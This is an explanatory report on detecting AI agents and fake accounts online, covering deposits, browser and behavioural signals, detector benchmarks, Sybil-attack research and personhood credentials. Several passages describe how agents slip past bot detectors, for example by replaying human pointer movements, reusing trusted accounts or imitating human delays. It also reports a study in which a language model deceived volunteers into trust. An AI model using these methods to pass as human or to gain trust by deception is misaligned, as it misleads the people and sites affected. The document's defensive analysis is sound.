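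Loder and colleagues considered giving forfeited bonds to a charity or the government, which would remove the temptation without wasting the money. A platform that holds deposits should also give up the interest. At 5%, a million deposits of $10 earn $500,000 a year even if nobody forfeits a deposit. In the earlier example, interest made up 50 cents of the honest user's 60-cent cost. Returning it to users would cut that cost to 10 cents and save the attacker only 4 cents.

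Appeals are harder to provide cheaply. If a moderator earns $20 an hour and needs ten minutes to review a case, each appeal costs $3.33, a third of a $10 deposit. Levine doubted that rules and tribunals for email bonds would cost less than the spam. With a deposit of 37.5 cents, hardly anyone would bother to appeal, so a platform could wrongly take thousands of deposits and receive few complaints. A deposit of $100 would make careful review affordable, but few people would put up that much to join a forum.

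## Can behaviour and browser signals tell an agent from a person?

A site that takes deposits has to detect abuse before it can keep a deposit, and a site that charges nothing may rely on detection alone. A detector can only infer whether a person is at the keyboard, using five kinds of evidence: the network address, the browser's fingerprint, typing and pointer movement, the account's history, and the account's links to other accounts.

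### What each layer can show

A site can see a visitor's network address before the page loads. An address in a data centre is suspicious because few people browse from one. Checking for such addresses works against an agent that runs on a cloud company's machines, but an agent on somebody's laptop uses its owner's home connection. Cloud agents can also connect through home networks. Fayolle, Bouhenniche and colleagues found in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* that one cloud agent came from 34 different networks and another from 35. An address-checking service recognised at most 2% of their addresses as belonging to data centres.

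A browser's fingerprint starts to form when it opens an encrypted connection, because the way it lists its supported encryption methods is characteristic of the software. Scripts on the page can then read the screen size, the number of processor cores and many other details. Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) sort these signals into three tiers. Signals in the top tier serve only to reveal automation, while those in the bottom tier are ordinary traits, such as the browser's version, that are informative only in combination. Of the sites they scanned successfully, 46% checked for at least one top-tier signal. An agent working inside its owner's everyday browser may show none of these signs of automation, since the browser is genuine.

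Typing and pointer movement can reveal an AI agent. In *Introducing Precursor*, Elmore and Wolters describe how a person's pointer tends to travel in an arc set by the wrist, trembles slightly, and pauses before a click while the person takes in what is on the screen. Agents often paste a whole answer or jump straight to a button. But people paste text too, and some use dictation software or navigate by keyboard, so unusual input doesn't prove that a visitor is an agent.

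Behavioural signals are especially useful for surveys. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) recommends recording typing rhythm, pointer paths and switches between windows, partly to catch people who fill in the survey themselves but get their answers from a chatbot. Their IP address and browser would not reveal this.

An account's age and its owner's past behaviour are a good guide to how the owner will behave, but they don't show who is using the account now. The owner may have sold it or handed it to an agent for ten minutes. Lee and Elmore, in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, report that many sessions switch from human to agent and back, for example when a shopper lets an assistant handle the checkout.

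Links between accounts can expose an operator whose agents each look human. If 500 new accounts share a device, or type with exactly the same rhythm, they are unlikely to belong to 500 different people. However, accounts may also share a trait because their users chose the same product. In Fayolle's data, ChatGPT Agent always reported the same screen size, which no other tool used, so judged by screen size alone, thousands of its unrelated customers would look like one operator.

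### How well the layers work in experiments

Fayolle and colleagues set up test websites and sent six agents to them in January and February 2026, along with scripted browsers and simple scrapers. They also visited the sites themselves. They trained a classifier on 80% of the visits, then used it to identify the tool or human behind each remaining visit. The table shows its average accuracy over ten rounds.

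| Evidence | Visits identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Encrypted connection | 45.4% |
| Network address | 59.6% |
| Connection and address | 80.6% |
| Browser fingerprint | 93.1% |
| All of these | 99.3% |

Each round tested about 274 visits, so 99.3% means roughly two mistakes. Some agents have modes meant to hide automation, but these modes often made the agents easier to spot because they produced combinations of traits that real browsers don't have.

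All the human visits came from the researchers' own two Linux computers. Some of the agents ran on the same machines, a useful control because the classifier could not have identified those agents by their hardware. But the experiment can't show how often the classifier would mistake a stranger with an old phone or unusual browser for an agent.

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) used a broader group of people and also measured behaviour. Seven agents made 1,000 visits each to book a flight, shop or post on a forum, and 56 students did the same tasks on their own computers. Browser fingerprints were of limited use when several agents shared one. Behaviour distinguished the agents from people and from each other. Some agents pasted text, others typed it, and some repeatedly deleted and retyped what they had written. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) likewise found that Claude, Gemini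 and ChatGPT had almost identical network fingerprints but differed in keystrokes and pointer movements.

How well a browser fingerprint identifies an agent depends on where the agent runs. A cloud service often gives every customer the same unusual kind of machine, which is easy to recognise, but an agent running in its user's own browser has that browser's fingerprint.

Wang's classifier detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one. The comparison favours the classifier because it was trained on the same agents doing the same tasks, whereas Cloudflare's system has to handle any traffic that arrives.

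In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) looked for what identifies AI agents. They recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated Chrome through Playwright, a common program for controlling browsers. They trained four types of classifier to sort visitors into humans and bots. Three labelled 30%, 34.5% and 39.1% of the agent sessions as human. When the researchers added "agent" as a third label, their classifiers recognised every agent, even when it replayed pointer movements recorded from people.

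The classifiers had learned to recognise Playwright, the program controlling the browser, rather than how Claude reasons. Playwright doesn't produce the stream of small pointer events that a physical mouse does. A change to Playwright, or an agent that controls the browser in another way, could remove this clue. Some of the perfect separation may also reflect different tasks, because the human sessions came from a separate collection of people solving CAPTCHAs, while the agents filled in forms and read Wikipedia.

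Choudhary and colleagues also found that one measure used alone, the straightness of the pointer's path, labelled everybody an agent. It therefore caught every agent but also misclassified every human. Detection rates mean little unless false-positive rates are reported with them.

### From a score to a decision

Many sites apply two cut-offs to a detector's score. They admit visitors whose scores suggest a person, block those whose scores suggest a machine, and challenge anyone in between with a CAPTCHA or a phone code. Lee and Elmore describe a similar distinction at Cloudflare, which labels a visit "definitely automated" if it matches a known bot and "likely automated" if a statistical model rates it that way.

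The best cut-off depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose admitting an agent costs the site H, turning away a person costs it C, and a visitor has a probability p of being an agent. Blocking makes sense when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which is the same as

**p > C / (C + H)**

A forum that loses 50 cents to each spammer and values a new member at $5 should block only visitors who are more than 91% likely to be agents. A survey firm that loses $1 on each false response, and can replace a respondent for 20 cents, should block anyone who is more than 17% likely to be an agent. Neither can treat a detection score as a probability without first checking its scores against visitors it knows to be people or agents. A reCAPTCHA score of 0.5, for example, doesn't necessarily mean a 50% chance that the visitor is human.

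Many detectors score a visitor once, at sign-up or login. Cloudflare's *Precursor introduces session-based bot detection* (2026) announced a product that keeps updating that score during a visit and can challenge someone who has already passed a check. Elmore and Wolters explain that it cross-checks its evidence, for instance by confirming that typing happens only while a text field is selected, and that reloading the page doesn't erase the record. Within weeks Precursor was making 206 million evaluations a day, but Cloudflare's posts give neither a detection rate nor a false-positive rate.

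If a site blocks every bot it detects, it helps bot developers evade detection, because they can tell at once whether a change has worked. Cloudflare therefore plans to let sites respond to suspected bots by randomly blocking, challenging or admitting them. This should slow developers down, but people flagged by mistake will get the same unpredictable treatment.

### What commercial detectors caught

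In October 2026 the vendor Proof of Human ran three agents and two scripted bots 20 times each against five detection systems, including its own. reCAPTCHA v3 detected 95%, 100% and 72% of the three agents' runs, but missed every run by a scripted browser disguised as an ordinary one. hCaptcha detected 16%, 0% and 6% of the agents' runs, and Turnstile detected none.

With 20 runs, every rate should be a multiple of 5%, so the company must have left some runs out of the count. Samples this small give little information about low rates. A detector that catches one run in ten has a 12% chance of missing 20 in a row. But chance can't explain the gap between reCAPTCHA v3 and the other two.

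Roundtable, which makes Proof of Human, had earlier published a larger comparison, *Benchmarking Bot Detection Systems Against Modern AI Agents*. It put each of five systems through 150 automated sessions, divided equally among simple scripts, browser automation tools and AI agents. The systems detected between 33% and 87% of sessions, and Roundtable's own product detected the most. Systems that used behaviour did better than those that relied mainly on the device. Roundtable says it didn't measure false positives or test a determined attacker. It also counted a session as detected whenever hCaptcha showed a puzzle that the agent failed to solve, and many agents refused to try, so hCaptcha's result was a best case.

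Resemble AI, another vendor, reported an even wider gap. It said six popular tools caught only 3.1% to 14.8% of the disguised agents in its test, while its own new detector caught at least 98.8%, according to *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents* (Rijo, 2026). Resemble AI has not published the number of sessions, the agents it used or how often its detector wrongly flags people, so sites can't use the 98.8% figure to choose a detector. The low figures for the other tools are more believable because independent researchers have found similar weaknesses.

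Fayolle and colleagues tested 16 combinations of agent, model and mode against standard defences. Ten got past reCAPTCHA v3 and 14 got past Turnstile. Two of the six agents got past every defence with a particular model.

On the open web, many sites don't try to stop bots. Gundelach and colleagues visited the home pages of 10,000 popular sites with four automated browsers, all from data-centre addresses. The sites blocked the most conspicuous browser, which ran without a visible window, 15.2% of the time and the other three about 7%. Sign-up pages may be stricter. *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 65.3% of the 21,491 sites in DataDome's survey let in all ten test bots. DataDome sells bot protection, but its result is consistent with the university study by Gundelach and colleagues.

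### What reCAPTCHA v3 responds to

reCAPTCHA v3 stopped most of the agents in Proof of Human's test but let through most of Fayolle's combinations. Ousat and colleagues partly explain the difference. They tested solver services, which rarely passed reCAPTCHA v3, and eight browser agents. Whether an agent passed depended on the history of the account it presented, not on how it moved.

Newly set-up test agents probably have no history that Google trusts. If that was true of the agents in Proof of Human's test, they would have scored badly whatever they did on the page. The 95% and 100% would then reflect their lack of history rather than any ability to recognise an agent. The missed scripted browser fits this explanation, because a system that recognised mechanical behaviour should have caught it.

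Account history can't fully explain the results, though, because Fayolle's scripted browsers also passed. They came from university addresses, which usually have a good reputation. Ousat and colleagues add that Google keeps its scoring secret and that scores can drift over time and differ between sites. A site owner therefore shouldn't take 95% as the chance of catching the next agent. An agent that answers a paid survey from its user's everyday account has a real account history, so reCAPTCHA v3 is likely to accept it.

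Once Ousat and colleagues had a suitable account, they could keep reusing it, and reCAPTCHA v3 added no measurable cost per attempt. In the profit condition, the account is therefore a set-up cost, and this defence adds almost nothing to the marginal cost. A stricter cut-off would not help, because these visits scored as high as those of real people. Ousat and colleagues argue that a detector has to rely on something ordinary people have, or it will shut them out, and that an attacker can usually get the same thing.

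They advise sites to tie trust to something an attacker can't move from one machine to another. One way is device attestation, in which a phone or computer provides evidence that it is genuine, typically by signing a statement with a secret key locked inside its hardware. A site can check this evidence and limit how many accounts each device opens. Google and Apple already offer such checks to app developers. An operator who wants more accounts than the limit allows has to buy more devices, which brings back a cost per account.

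That cost depends on how many sites one device can serve. If a second-hand phone costs $50 and a forum allows one account per phone, a spammer targeting only that forum pays $50 an account. But a seller who opens one account on each of 500 platforms with the same phone pays 10 cents an account, much as SIM farms spread the price of a card. Attestation also can't show who is using the device. An agent on its owner's phone would pass, so this defence limits bulk accounts far better than it keeps agents out of a survey.

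### How many people a detector blocks

Even a good detector blocks many people when most visitors are human. Suppose a site gets 1,000,000 visits, 5% of them from agents, and its detector blocks 90% of agent visits and mistakenly blocks 1% of human visits. It then blocks 45,000 of the 50,000 agent visits and 9,500 of the 950,000 human visits. About 17% of the 54,500 blocked visits came from people.

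In general, if a fraction p of visits come from agents, the detection rate is d and the false-positive rate is f, the share of blocked visits that were human is

**f × (1 − p) / (f × (1 − p) + d × p)**

The table keeps detection at 90% and changes the other two numbers.

| Share of agents | False-positive rate | Agents stopped | People blocked | People among those blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 45,000 | 9,500 | 17% |
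| 0.5% | 1% | 4,500 | 9,950 | 69% |
| 5% | 0.01% | 45,000 | 95 | 0.2% |
| 0.5% | 0.01% | 4,500 | about 100 | 2% |

For many sites, an agent share of 5% may be too high. *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* (2026) describes agent traffic as a tiny percentage of the total in 2025, despite its rapid growth. The share could be far larger on a sign-up page that is lucrative for attackers.

The detection rate also matters. A detector that caught 14.8% of agents, as the best of the six tools in Resemble AI's test did, would stop 7,400 of them. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it would also block 9,500 people, more than half of all the visitors it blocked.

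Vendors claim very low false-positive rates. AIMultiple reports that DataDome puts its rate below 0.01%, meaning that fewer than one person in 10,000 sees a challenge. To calculate this rate, a company has to know which challenged visitors were human. If it counts those who solve the challenge, it will include some agents and miss people who give up. A detector can also keep the rate low by rarely challenging or blocking visitors. AIMultiple measured a block rate of only 16% across 92 sites that use DataDome.

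Small experiments can't show that a detector rarely mistakes people for agents. Even if a detector flagged none of 56 people, its true false-positive rate could be about 5%. A study would have to test around 300 people without flagging any of them to show with reasonable confidence that the rate is below 1%, and around 30,000 to show that it is below 0.01%.

A site can turn away fewer people by challenging suspicious visitors instead of blocking them. Suppose the flagged visitors in the first example get a CAPTCHA that people solve 94% of the time and agents 72%, about the rates Zhang and colleagues measured for people and for their trained model. Only 570 people would then be kept out, instead of 9,500. But 32,400 of the flagged agents would pass, along with the 5,000 that the detector missed, so about three quarters of all agents would get through.

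### Better imitation against longer observation

Agents could behave much more like people than they do now. *Turing Test on Screen* (2026), a benchmark for making phone agents look human, notes that today's agents vary their decisions but often carry them out mechanically. Developers can work on this without a better model. *Whose Agent Are You?* already describes one agent's behaviour as human-like.

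Roundtable, by contrast, argues in *CAPTCHAs can still detect AI agents* (Agrawal, Rmus and Hardy) that AI systems reach human-like answers by measurably different processes, and it expects larger models to widen the gap. Its *Proof of Human. Creating the Invisible Turing Test for the Internet* gives the example of the Stroop task, in which people take longer to name the colour of a word's letters when the word names another colour, but a program does not. Yet Roundtable concedes that someone could easily write a bot that imitates this delay. An agent can evade detection by reproducing the traces that the detector measures, even if it doesn't think like a person.

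Vendors also argue that imitation costs too much. Elmore and Wolters say that having to simulate a whole session makes bots more expensive to build and run. Building is mostly a one-time cost, since one program that moves a pointer convincingly can serve any number of accounts. But running costs recur with each account. If a believable visit takes ten minutes instead of one, each browser can open only a tenth as many accounts in the same time.

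Castle's *While anti-bot vendors talk about AI agents* questions whether bulk attackers will use general-purpose agents. It argues that someone who wants thousands of accounts will build a bot for the job and use AI to write and repair it. Castle sells bot detection too, but the argument makes economic sense, because an attacker with a purpose-built bot doesn't pay for a model's reasoning at every step. A detector trained on the behaviour of popular agents could miss these bots entirely.

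Defenders also have an advantage, because they can observe an account over many sessions before acting. Suppose a detector flags 30% of an agent's sessions and 1% of a person's. It performs poorly on a single session. But if the site watches each account for 20 sessions and acts only after three flags, it will catch about 96% of the agents and wrongly accuse about one person in 1,000.

This calculation assumes that each session is an independent test, which is too optimistic. An agent that fools the detector once will probably do so again with the same software, and a person who uses a screen reader may look odd on every visit. Waiting helps most when later sessions provide a different kind of evidence, such as what the account posts or whom it contacts.

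Comparing accounts with each other can reveal a shared operator before any of them misbehaves. Twitter's purge of the merchants' accounts caught even those that hadn't been sold yet, presumably because of how the merchants had created them. But the merchants soon had working accounts to sell again, so a site has to keep comparing. It also has to do much of this work itself. Cloudflare, for instance, doesn't connect Precursor's behavioural data to user accounts. This protects visitors' privacy, but it means the data can't directly show that 500 accounts share an operator.

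Both methods need either time to observe an account or several accounts to compare. A forum can watch a new member for months and remove the account later, but a survey firm may see a respondent for only ten minutes before it pays. If that respondent uses a single agent to answer from a genuine account, the firm has no later behaviour to watch and no second account to compare.

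## What has research on Sybil attacks established about counting people online?

Researchers studying peer-to-peer networks, in which users' computers store files or do work for each other, first asked whether anyone can count the parties behind a set of identities if no authority vouches for those identities. The question mattered because keeping copies of a file on five other machines protects it only if different parties run them. Looking for online accounts that share an operator raises the same question.

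Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) used four short proofs to give a mostly negative answer to whether people can be counted online. In his model, every honest party presents one identity, and an attacker tries to present many. Nobody can see who is behind an identity, so two identities can directly prove that they belong to different parties only by doing something together that one party couldn't do alone.

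He first shows that an attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can present ρ identities. The weakest participant must be able to pass the test, so an attacker with ρ times the resources can pass as many tests as ρ such participants.

Even this limit holds only if the tester tests every identity at the same time. Otherwise the attacker can use the same computer to pass the test for one identity after another, without limit. Storage is a partial exception. A tester can give each identity a large amount of data to store and keep asking for excerpts, so the attacker can't reuse the space.

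The other two results concern systems that admit a newcomer when q existing members vouch for them. A group of q attackers can then admit any number of fake identities. A smaller group can do the same if it has the resources of q weak participants plus one more for each attacker in the group, because it can first create the vouching identities it lacks. If honest members don't coordinate when they test newcomers, a single attacker with minimal resources can get one identity for every q honest members by showing a different identity to each group of q in turn. With 1,000 honest members and ten members required to vouch for each newcomer, that makes 100 identities.

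### What the proofs mean for fees and puzzles

Suppose a forum charges 20 cents per account because the poorest visitor it wants can pay no more. Someone with $1,000 can then open 5,000 accounts. The size of this advantage depends on which resource the forum requires. Laurie and Clayton estimated that fast computers solve suitable puzzles about four times as quickly as slow ones, before counting hijacked machines, whereas people's bank balances differ by factors of thousands.

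A site that takes sign-ups around the clock can't easily test everyone at once, so an attacker can reuse the same computers and CAPTCHA workers for one account after another. A fee is harder to reuse because the attacker no longer has the money. A deposit works much like Douceur's stored data, since the same $10 can't back two accounts at once, but the attacker can reuse the money after the site returns it.

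Douceur's proofs address what an attacker can do, but not whether doing it would be profitable. A forum spammer who can afford 5,000 accounts may still open none, because each would lose money. The results therefore matter more for votes than for spam, because an attacker may accept a loss to win a vote.

None of the four results applies if an authority gives each party exactly one identity. Douceur included implicit authorities, such as whoever allocates the IP addresses that a system uses to tell users apart. He warned that an unrelated change could undermine such a system. This later happened with phone numbers, when internet phone services began giving out numbers for free.

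### Friendship as the scarce resource

If money and computing power are too unequally distributed, a defence could rely on something hard to buy in bulk. In *SybilGuard*, Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues (2006) proposed using trust. Two members are linked only if they know each other well, as colleagues or relatives do, and have exchanged a secret key outside the system, perhaps by phone. An attacker can invent a million members and link them to each other at will, but must win an honest member's trust to create a link to that member, called an attack edge.

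SybilGuard exploits the shortage of attack edges by tracing routes through the network. Each member has a fixed, random table that assigns every incoming link its own outgoing link. Routes that arrive on the same link therefore stay together from then on, and routes that arrive on different links leave on different links. Every member traces routes of w steps and registers with everyone along them. To decide whether to accept a newcomer, a member finds where one of its routes crosses one of the newcomer's and asks the member at that point to check that the newcomer is registered there.

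Suppose routes are three steps long. Mallory has persuaded one honest member, Ben, to trust her, and has invented 1,000 people behind that link. Ben's table sends every route arriving from Mallory to Cara, and Cara's table sends every route arriving from Ben to Dev. For each link, a register has three places, one each for routes on their first, second and third steps.

| Register | First step | Second step | Third step |
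|---|---|---|---|
| Ben's, for the link from Mallory | Fake 1 | Fake 2 | Fake 3 |
| Cara's, for the link from Ben | Ben | Fake 1 | Fake 2 |
| Dev's, for the link from Cara | Cara | Ben | Fake 1 |

Vera, an honest member whose route passes through Ben, can accept at most three of Mallory's fake identities, however Mallory arranges her side of the network. The other 997 never get a place. If Vera's route meets theirs at Cara instead, she can accept at most two. An honest newcomer whose route reaches Cara by another link has a separate place there, so Vera can accept him.

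In general, each attack edge lets in at most w fakes, where w is the length of the routes, so g attack edges let in at most g × w. The routes must be long enough for those of two honest members to cross, and the length needed grows roughly as √n × log n for n members. But longer routes are also more likely to stray among the fakes, where the attacker controls them. The chance of this is at most g × w / n, which is about 10% with a million members, 50 attack edges and a w of about 2,000. Members reduce the risk by tracing a route along each of their links and accepting a newcomer only if at least half of these routes cross the newcomer's.

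*SybilLimit* (Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, 2008) improved the bound by replacing the long routes with many short ones and comparing only the last link of each.

| | SybilGuard | SybilLimit |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in fakes accepted per attack edge | √n × log n | log n |
| Fakes per attack edge, with a million members | about 2,000 | about 10 |
| Attack edges needed for fakes to outnumber honest members | about 500 | nearly 100,000 |

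They also proved that no defence of this kind can outperform SybilLimit by more than a factor of log n. Under both schemes, a fake account in effect costs a fraction of what it costs to win a real person's trust, so the protection depends on how hard that trust is to win. If winning one person's trust costs an attacker $5, a fake account costs about 50 cents under SybilLimit and a quarter of a cent under SybilGuard.

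### Real communities can look like fakes

The schemes also assume that honest members form one well-connected network. Viswanath, Post and colleagues (2010) compared SybilGuard, SybilLimit and two similar schemes in *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses*. They found that all four in effect rank members by how well connected they are to a trusted member, placing that member's own community at the top and treating everyone else as suspicious. They also found that an ordinary algorithm for finding communities worked about as well.

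This works badly when honest people form several communities with few links between them. Viswanath and colleagues built networks of 512 honest members, attached 256 fakes by 40 links, and gradually separated the honest members into two groups. They measured how often each scheme ranked a randomly chosen fake below a randomly chosen honest member. As the two groups separated, every scheme's score fell to nearly 50%, the score expected from guessing. The schemes also did worse in real networks that were more sharply divided into communities, with a correlation of −0.81 across eight networks.

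An attacker who knows the network can do more damage with the same number of links. In experiments on a Facebook network of 514 graduate students, the fakes were linked to students close to the trusted member, and the schemes ranked fakes above real students. These fakes were artificial, so the results show that the schemes can fail but don't measure how often real attackers defeat them. A forum using such a scheme would also tend to shut out honest members of small or distant communities, because they have few links to people near the trusted member.

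### Fake accounts with real friends

In *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild*, Yang, Wilson and colleagues (2011) checked whether fake accounts cluster together by studying 667,723 accounts that Renren, then China's largest social network, had banned as fake. Only 20% were friends with even one other fake. The largest connected group contained 63,541 fakes, with about 135,000 links among themselves and 9.8 million to ordinary users, or about 155 such links per fake. Most of the links between fakes seem to have been accidental, because the software running the accounts sought out popular users, some of whom were also fake.

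Ordinary users on Renren accepted 26% of friend requests from fake accounts, compared with 79% of requests from real people. Users were clearly suspicious of the fakes, but an attacker needed to send only about four requests to gain each friend. SybilGuard and similar schemes look for groups of fakes with more links inside the group than outside it, and no group of fakes on Renren had that pattern.

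A 2011 experiment on Facebook produced similar results with accounts that the researchers ran. Over eight weeks, 102 automated accounts sent 8,570 friend requests, and 3,055 people accepted. Strangers chosen at random accepted 19% of the time. Later requests went to friends of people who had already accepted, and 55% of those succeeded. Another 331 requests came from users who contacted the fake accounts first. Facebook blocked 20 of the 102 accounts, apparently because users had reported them as spam. The accounts posted random quotations and did not hold conversations.

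Neither study quite refutes SybilGuard, because Yu and colleagues had specified strong trust, confirmed outside the system, and accepting a friend request requires no such trust. But online friendships are the links that large sites have. Few people would exchange secret keys with their relatives to join a forum, and newcomers who knew nobody there could not join at all.

Yang and colleagues had more success detecting fakes by their behaviour. Their detector looked at how many friend requests an account sent, how many people accepted, and whether its friends knew each other. In a test on 1,000 fakes and 1,000 real users, a version with simple cut-offs caught 98.7% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the real users. Renren used an adaptive version to find and ban about 100,000 accounts in six months. At a false-positive rate of 0.5%, Renren would wrongly flag 600,000 people across its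 120 million users, nearly as many as all the fakes in the study. Renren had also already caught the fakes in the study, so better-disguised accounts may have escaped both the detector and the study.

### Does conversational AI make friends more cheaply?

The detector on Renren relied partly on fake accounts sending friend requests rapidly and having few of them accepted. An AI agent could send fewer requests and talk to people first, which might raise its acceptance rate and remove two of the detector's three clues.

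The best evidence that a language model can win trust comes from research on romance scams. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), 22 volunteers texted two partners for a week, without knowing that one was a language model and the other a trained person. They reported trusting the model more. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, and 46% did so for the model and 18% for the person.

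With 22 volunteers, that is ten people against four. The researchers had also told everyone to spend at least 15 minutes a day on each partner, so the experiment can't show how many strangers would have replied without that instruction. The human partners had only six hours of training, and professional swindlers would probably have done better. Yu and colleagues thought attack edges would stay scarce because befriending many people in real life is difficult. Despite these limits, the result undermines that reasoning, because one model can keep up many conversations at once.

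The same study gives a reason to doubt that AI had already made such friendships cheaper. The researchers interviewed 34 insiders from scam compounds from late 2024 into 2025. All of them said that workers used ChatGPT daily to translate, polish or draft messages. But insiders also said that trafficked workers still cost less than a model running the conversations by itself. Model prices were falling, and because trafficked labour is horrifyingly cheap, a model may cost less than ordinary employees long before it costs less than trafficked workers.

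Bots can gain links to real people without deceiving them. In an experiment reported in *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (2025), 70.2% of the participants who could follow a language-model bot did so at least once, and many were aware that it was a bot. More than half of those followers followed it in all three rounds. The bot helped people form more accurate beliefs. A defence that treats links as evidence that an account belongs to a real person would count these links too.

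Agents may also learn to make the whole network look normal. Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Individual Mimicry*, found in simulations that bots trained on the structure of human networks were harder to detect from their links than earlier language-model bots, which formed few lasting connections with each other.

### When every identity is worth money

Cryptocurrency projects often give free tokens to their users, in what they call an airdrop. They count each blockchain address as a user, and creating another address costs almost nothing, so one person can collect tokens as thousands of users. Projects have an advantage over social networks because every past payment is public. They can look for addresses that received their first funds from the same source or moved money in the same pattern.

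*Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops* (2025) uses data from an airdrop connected with BAB, a non-transferable token that the exchange Binance issues to customers whose identity it has checked. The researchers grouped suspicious addresses by computer and examined them by hand. Owners could then appeal, and an address counted as a confirmed Sybil if nobody appealed or if reviewers rejected the appeal. Of the 193,701 addresses in the final data set, 23,240 (12%) were labelled Sybils. The researchers had first filtered out addresses that were unlikely to be useful, so 12% isn't the share of cheats among all recipients.

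The appeals make the labels more reliable, but not appealing is weak evidence of guilt. An honest owner who missed the notice, or thought the tokens weren't worth an argument, would count as a confirmed Sybil. Honest users can also match the patterns. For example, the researchers looked for a single transaction that sends funds to many addresses. An attacker might fund a thousand accounts this way, but an employer might also use one to pay its staff. If a project withholds tokens on such evidence, its mistakes cost people money, and it has no private knowledge of who they are that could settle the dispute.

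Some evidence of Sybil accounts appears only after a project has paid them. *Airdrops* (2023) maps a giveaway called Gemstone, in which the Sybil accounts passed their tokens to one exchange, making their shared operator easy to see.

Gitcoin, which funds open-source software, had an even stronger reason to worry about fake identities, because it used a method called quadratic funding. Donors give to projects, and a central fund adds more money according to how many people gave. A project that receives donations c₁, c₂ and so on should end up with

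**(√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²**

If one donor gives $100 to a project, the fund adds nothing. If a hundred donors give $1 each instead, the project receives 100², or $10,000, of which the fund pays $9,900. A project owner who can pose as a hundred donors therefore collects $9,900 from the fund.

Gitcoin responded with Passport, a tool that gave users points for evidence of identity, such as established accounts on other services. Gitcoin thought about the required score in terms of the cost of forgery, the amount an attacker would have to spend to fake enough evidence to reach it.

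But no single price is safe under quadratic funding. If n fake donors give $1 each and nobody else donates, the fund pays n² − n dollars. If each identity costs k dollars to forge, the attacker spends n × k and makes a profit once n is greater than k + 1. At $50 per identity, 51 fakes break even and 52 make money. Real rounds have a limited fund and scale payments down, so the attacker would need more fakes than this. Still, each additional fake is worth more than the last, while its price may stay the same or fall. The cost per giveaway also falls if the attacker reuses the forged accounts, as a SIM farm reuses its cards.

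### One identity each is not the same as one human each

None of these methods can count people exactly, but a channel can often manage with a limit on the number of fakes. Suppose an attacker has 100 attack edges and SybilLimit admits ten fakes for each. Then at most about 1,000 votes are false, and a result with a margin of 5,000 stands. Viswanath and colleagues suggested building on this by limiting what fakes can achieve instead of trying to find them all. SumUp, one of the schemes they compared, restricts how many votes can come from a poorly connected part of the network. They also pointed out that people have honest reasons for holding two accounts, such as keeping colleagues apart from family.

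None of this work depends on whether an identity's owner is a person. Douceur's proofs are about computers and hold no matter who runs them. SybilGuard would accept an AI agent that used its owner's only account and the trust of its owner's friends, and it would treat a person's second account as fake even if they typed every word. One account per person is roughly the right rule for a vote, but it would not guarantee a survey firm that people wrote the answers.

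## Do personhood credentials keep agents out?

SybilGuard and similar schemes try to infer from friendships how many people are behind a set of accounts. Douceur's proofs leave open a more direct option, in which an authority gives each party exactly one identity. Such an authority could normally track everything people do with that identity, so Adler and colleagues designed the personhood credential to prevent this.

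They require that an issuer give each person at most one credential, and that the holder's activity on different sites be impossible to link, even if the sites and the issuer pool their records. The issuer must also take some step against theft and transfer, such as making credentials expire.

Personhood credentials rely on AI being unable to pass as a person offline or forge well-designed cryptography, which was the judgment of Adler and colleagues in 2024. Credentials don't depend on how a visitor behaves on a page, so better imitation of human behavior there doesn't weaken them as it weakens a CAPTCHA.

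### From enrolment to a blocked second account

Suppose Ana wants to join a forum that allows one account per person.

1. Ana goes to an issuer, which checks that it has not enrolled her before. If it relies on passports, it marks her passport number as used.
2. Her phone creates a private key and a matching public key. The issuer adds the public key to its list of valid keys without recording that it is Ana's. The private key stays on her phone.
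3. When she signs up to the forum, her phone hashes the private key together with the forum's name. The result, say 7F3A, is her pseudonym there. Like the nullifier in a rate-limiting scheme, it exposes repeated use.
4. The phone sends 7F3A with a zero-knowledge proof. This shows that the sender holds a private key matching some public key on the list, and that 7F3A comes from that private key. It doesn't show which public key is hers.
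5. The forum checks the proof, finds no member called 7F3A and opens an account.
6. If Ana tries to open a second account, the same key and the same forum name give 7F3A again, and the forum refuses. If it has banned her, it refuses for the same reason.

At a survey site, the same key produces an unrelated pseudonym, such as C015. The two sites cannot link Ana's pseudonyms by comparing them, but they may still recognise her by her browser or email address, which the credential does not hide.

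World ID, the largest system of this kind, was built on the same principle. According to WorldDAO's copy of the project's older white paper, a person always produces the same nullifier in the same context. The latest version creates a single-use token for each verification, according to Mobile ID World's *World Ships World ID 4.0 App With Zoom, DocuSign Integrations*. That makes tracking harder, but a site that wants one account per person still needs some value that repeats when the person returns.

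### How an issuer tells one person from another

The cryptography preserves only the limit that the issuer enforces at enrolment. World, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded as Worldcoin, enforces it with an iris scanner called the Orb. According to the company's description in Forrester's *Worldcoin Orb Identity Verification Device Faces Headwinds In Mass Adoption*, the Orb photographs a visitor's eyes and face, converts the iris pattern to a code and checks that the person has never enrolled before. It then encrypts the images and sends them to the visitor's phone.

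The scan has to be extremely accurate, because the system compares each newcomer with everyone already enrolled. If it confused two people once in a billion comparisons, it would turn away about 1.8% of honest newcomers once 18 million people had enrolled. According to WorldDAO, the white paper argues that irises are the best way to check uniqueness worldwide.

Personhood credentials based on government documents don't need a new biometric database. Many passports contain a chip with data signed by the issuing state. Software can check the signature and create a zero-knowledge proof that the holder has a valid passport, without revealing whose it is. British Columbia already issues a similar credential. A photo of a document is much weaker evidence because AI can fake it. A dual citizen may also have two genuine passports, and so could get two credentials.

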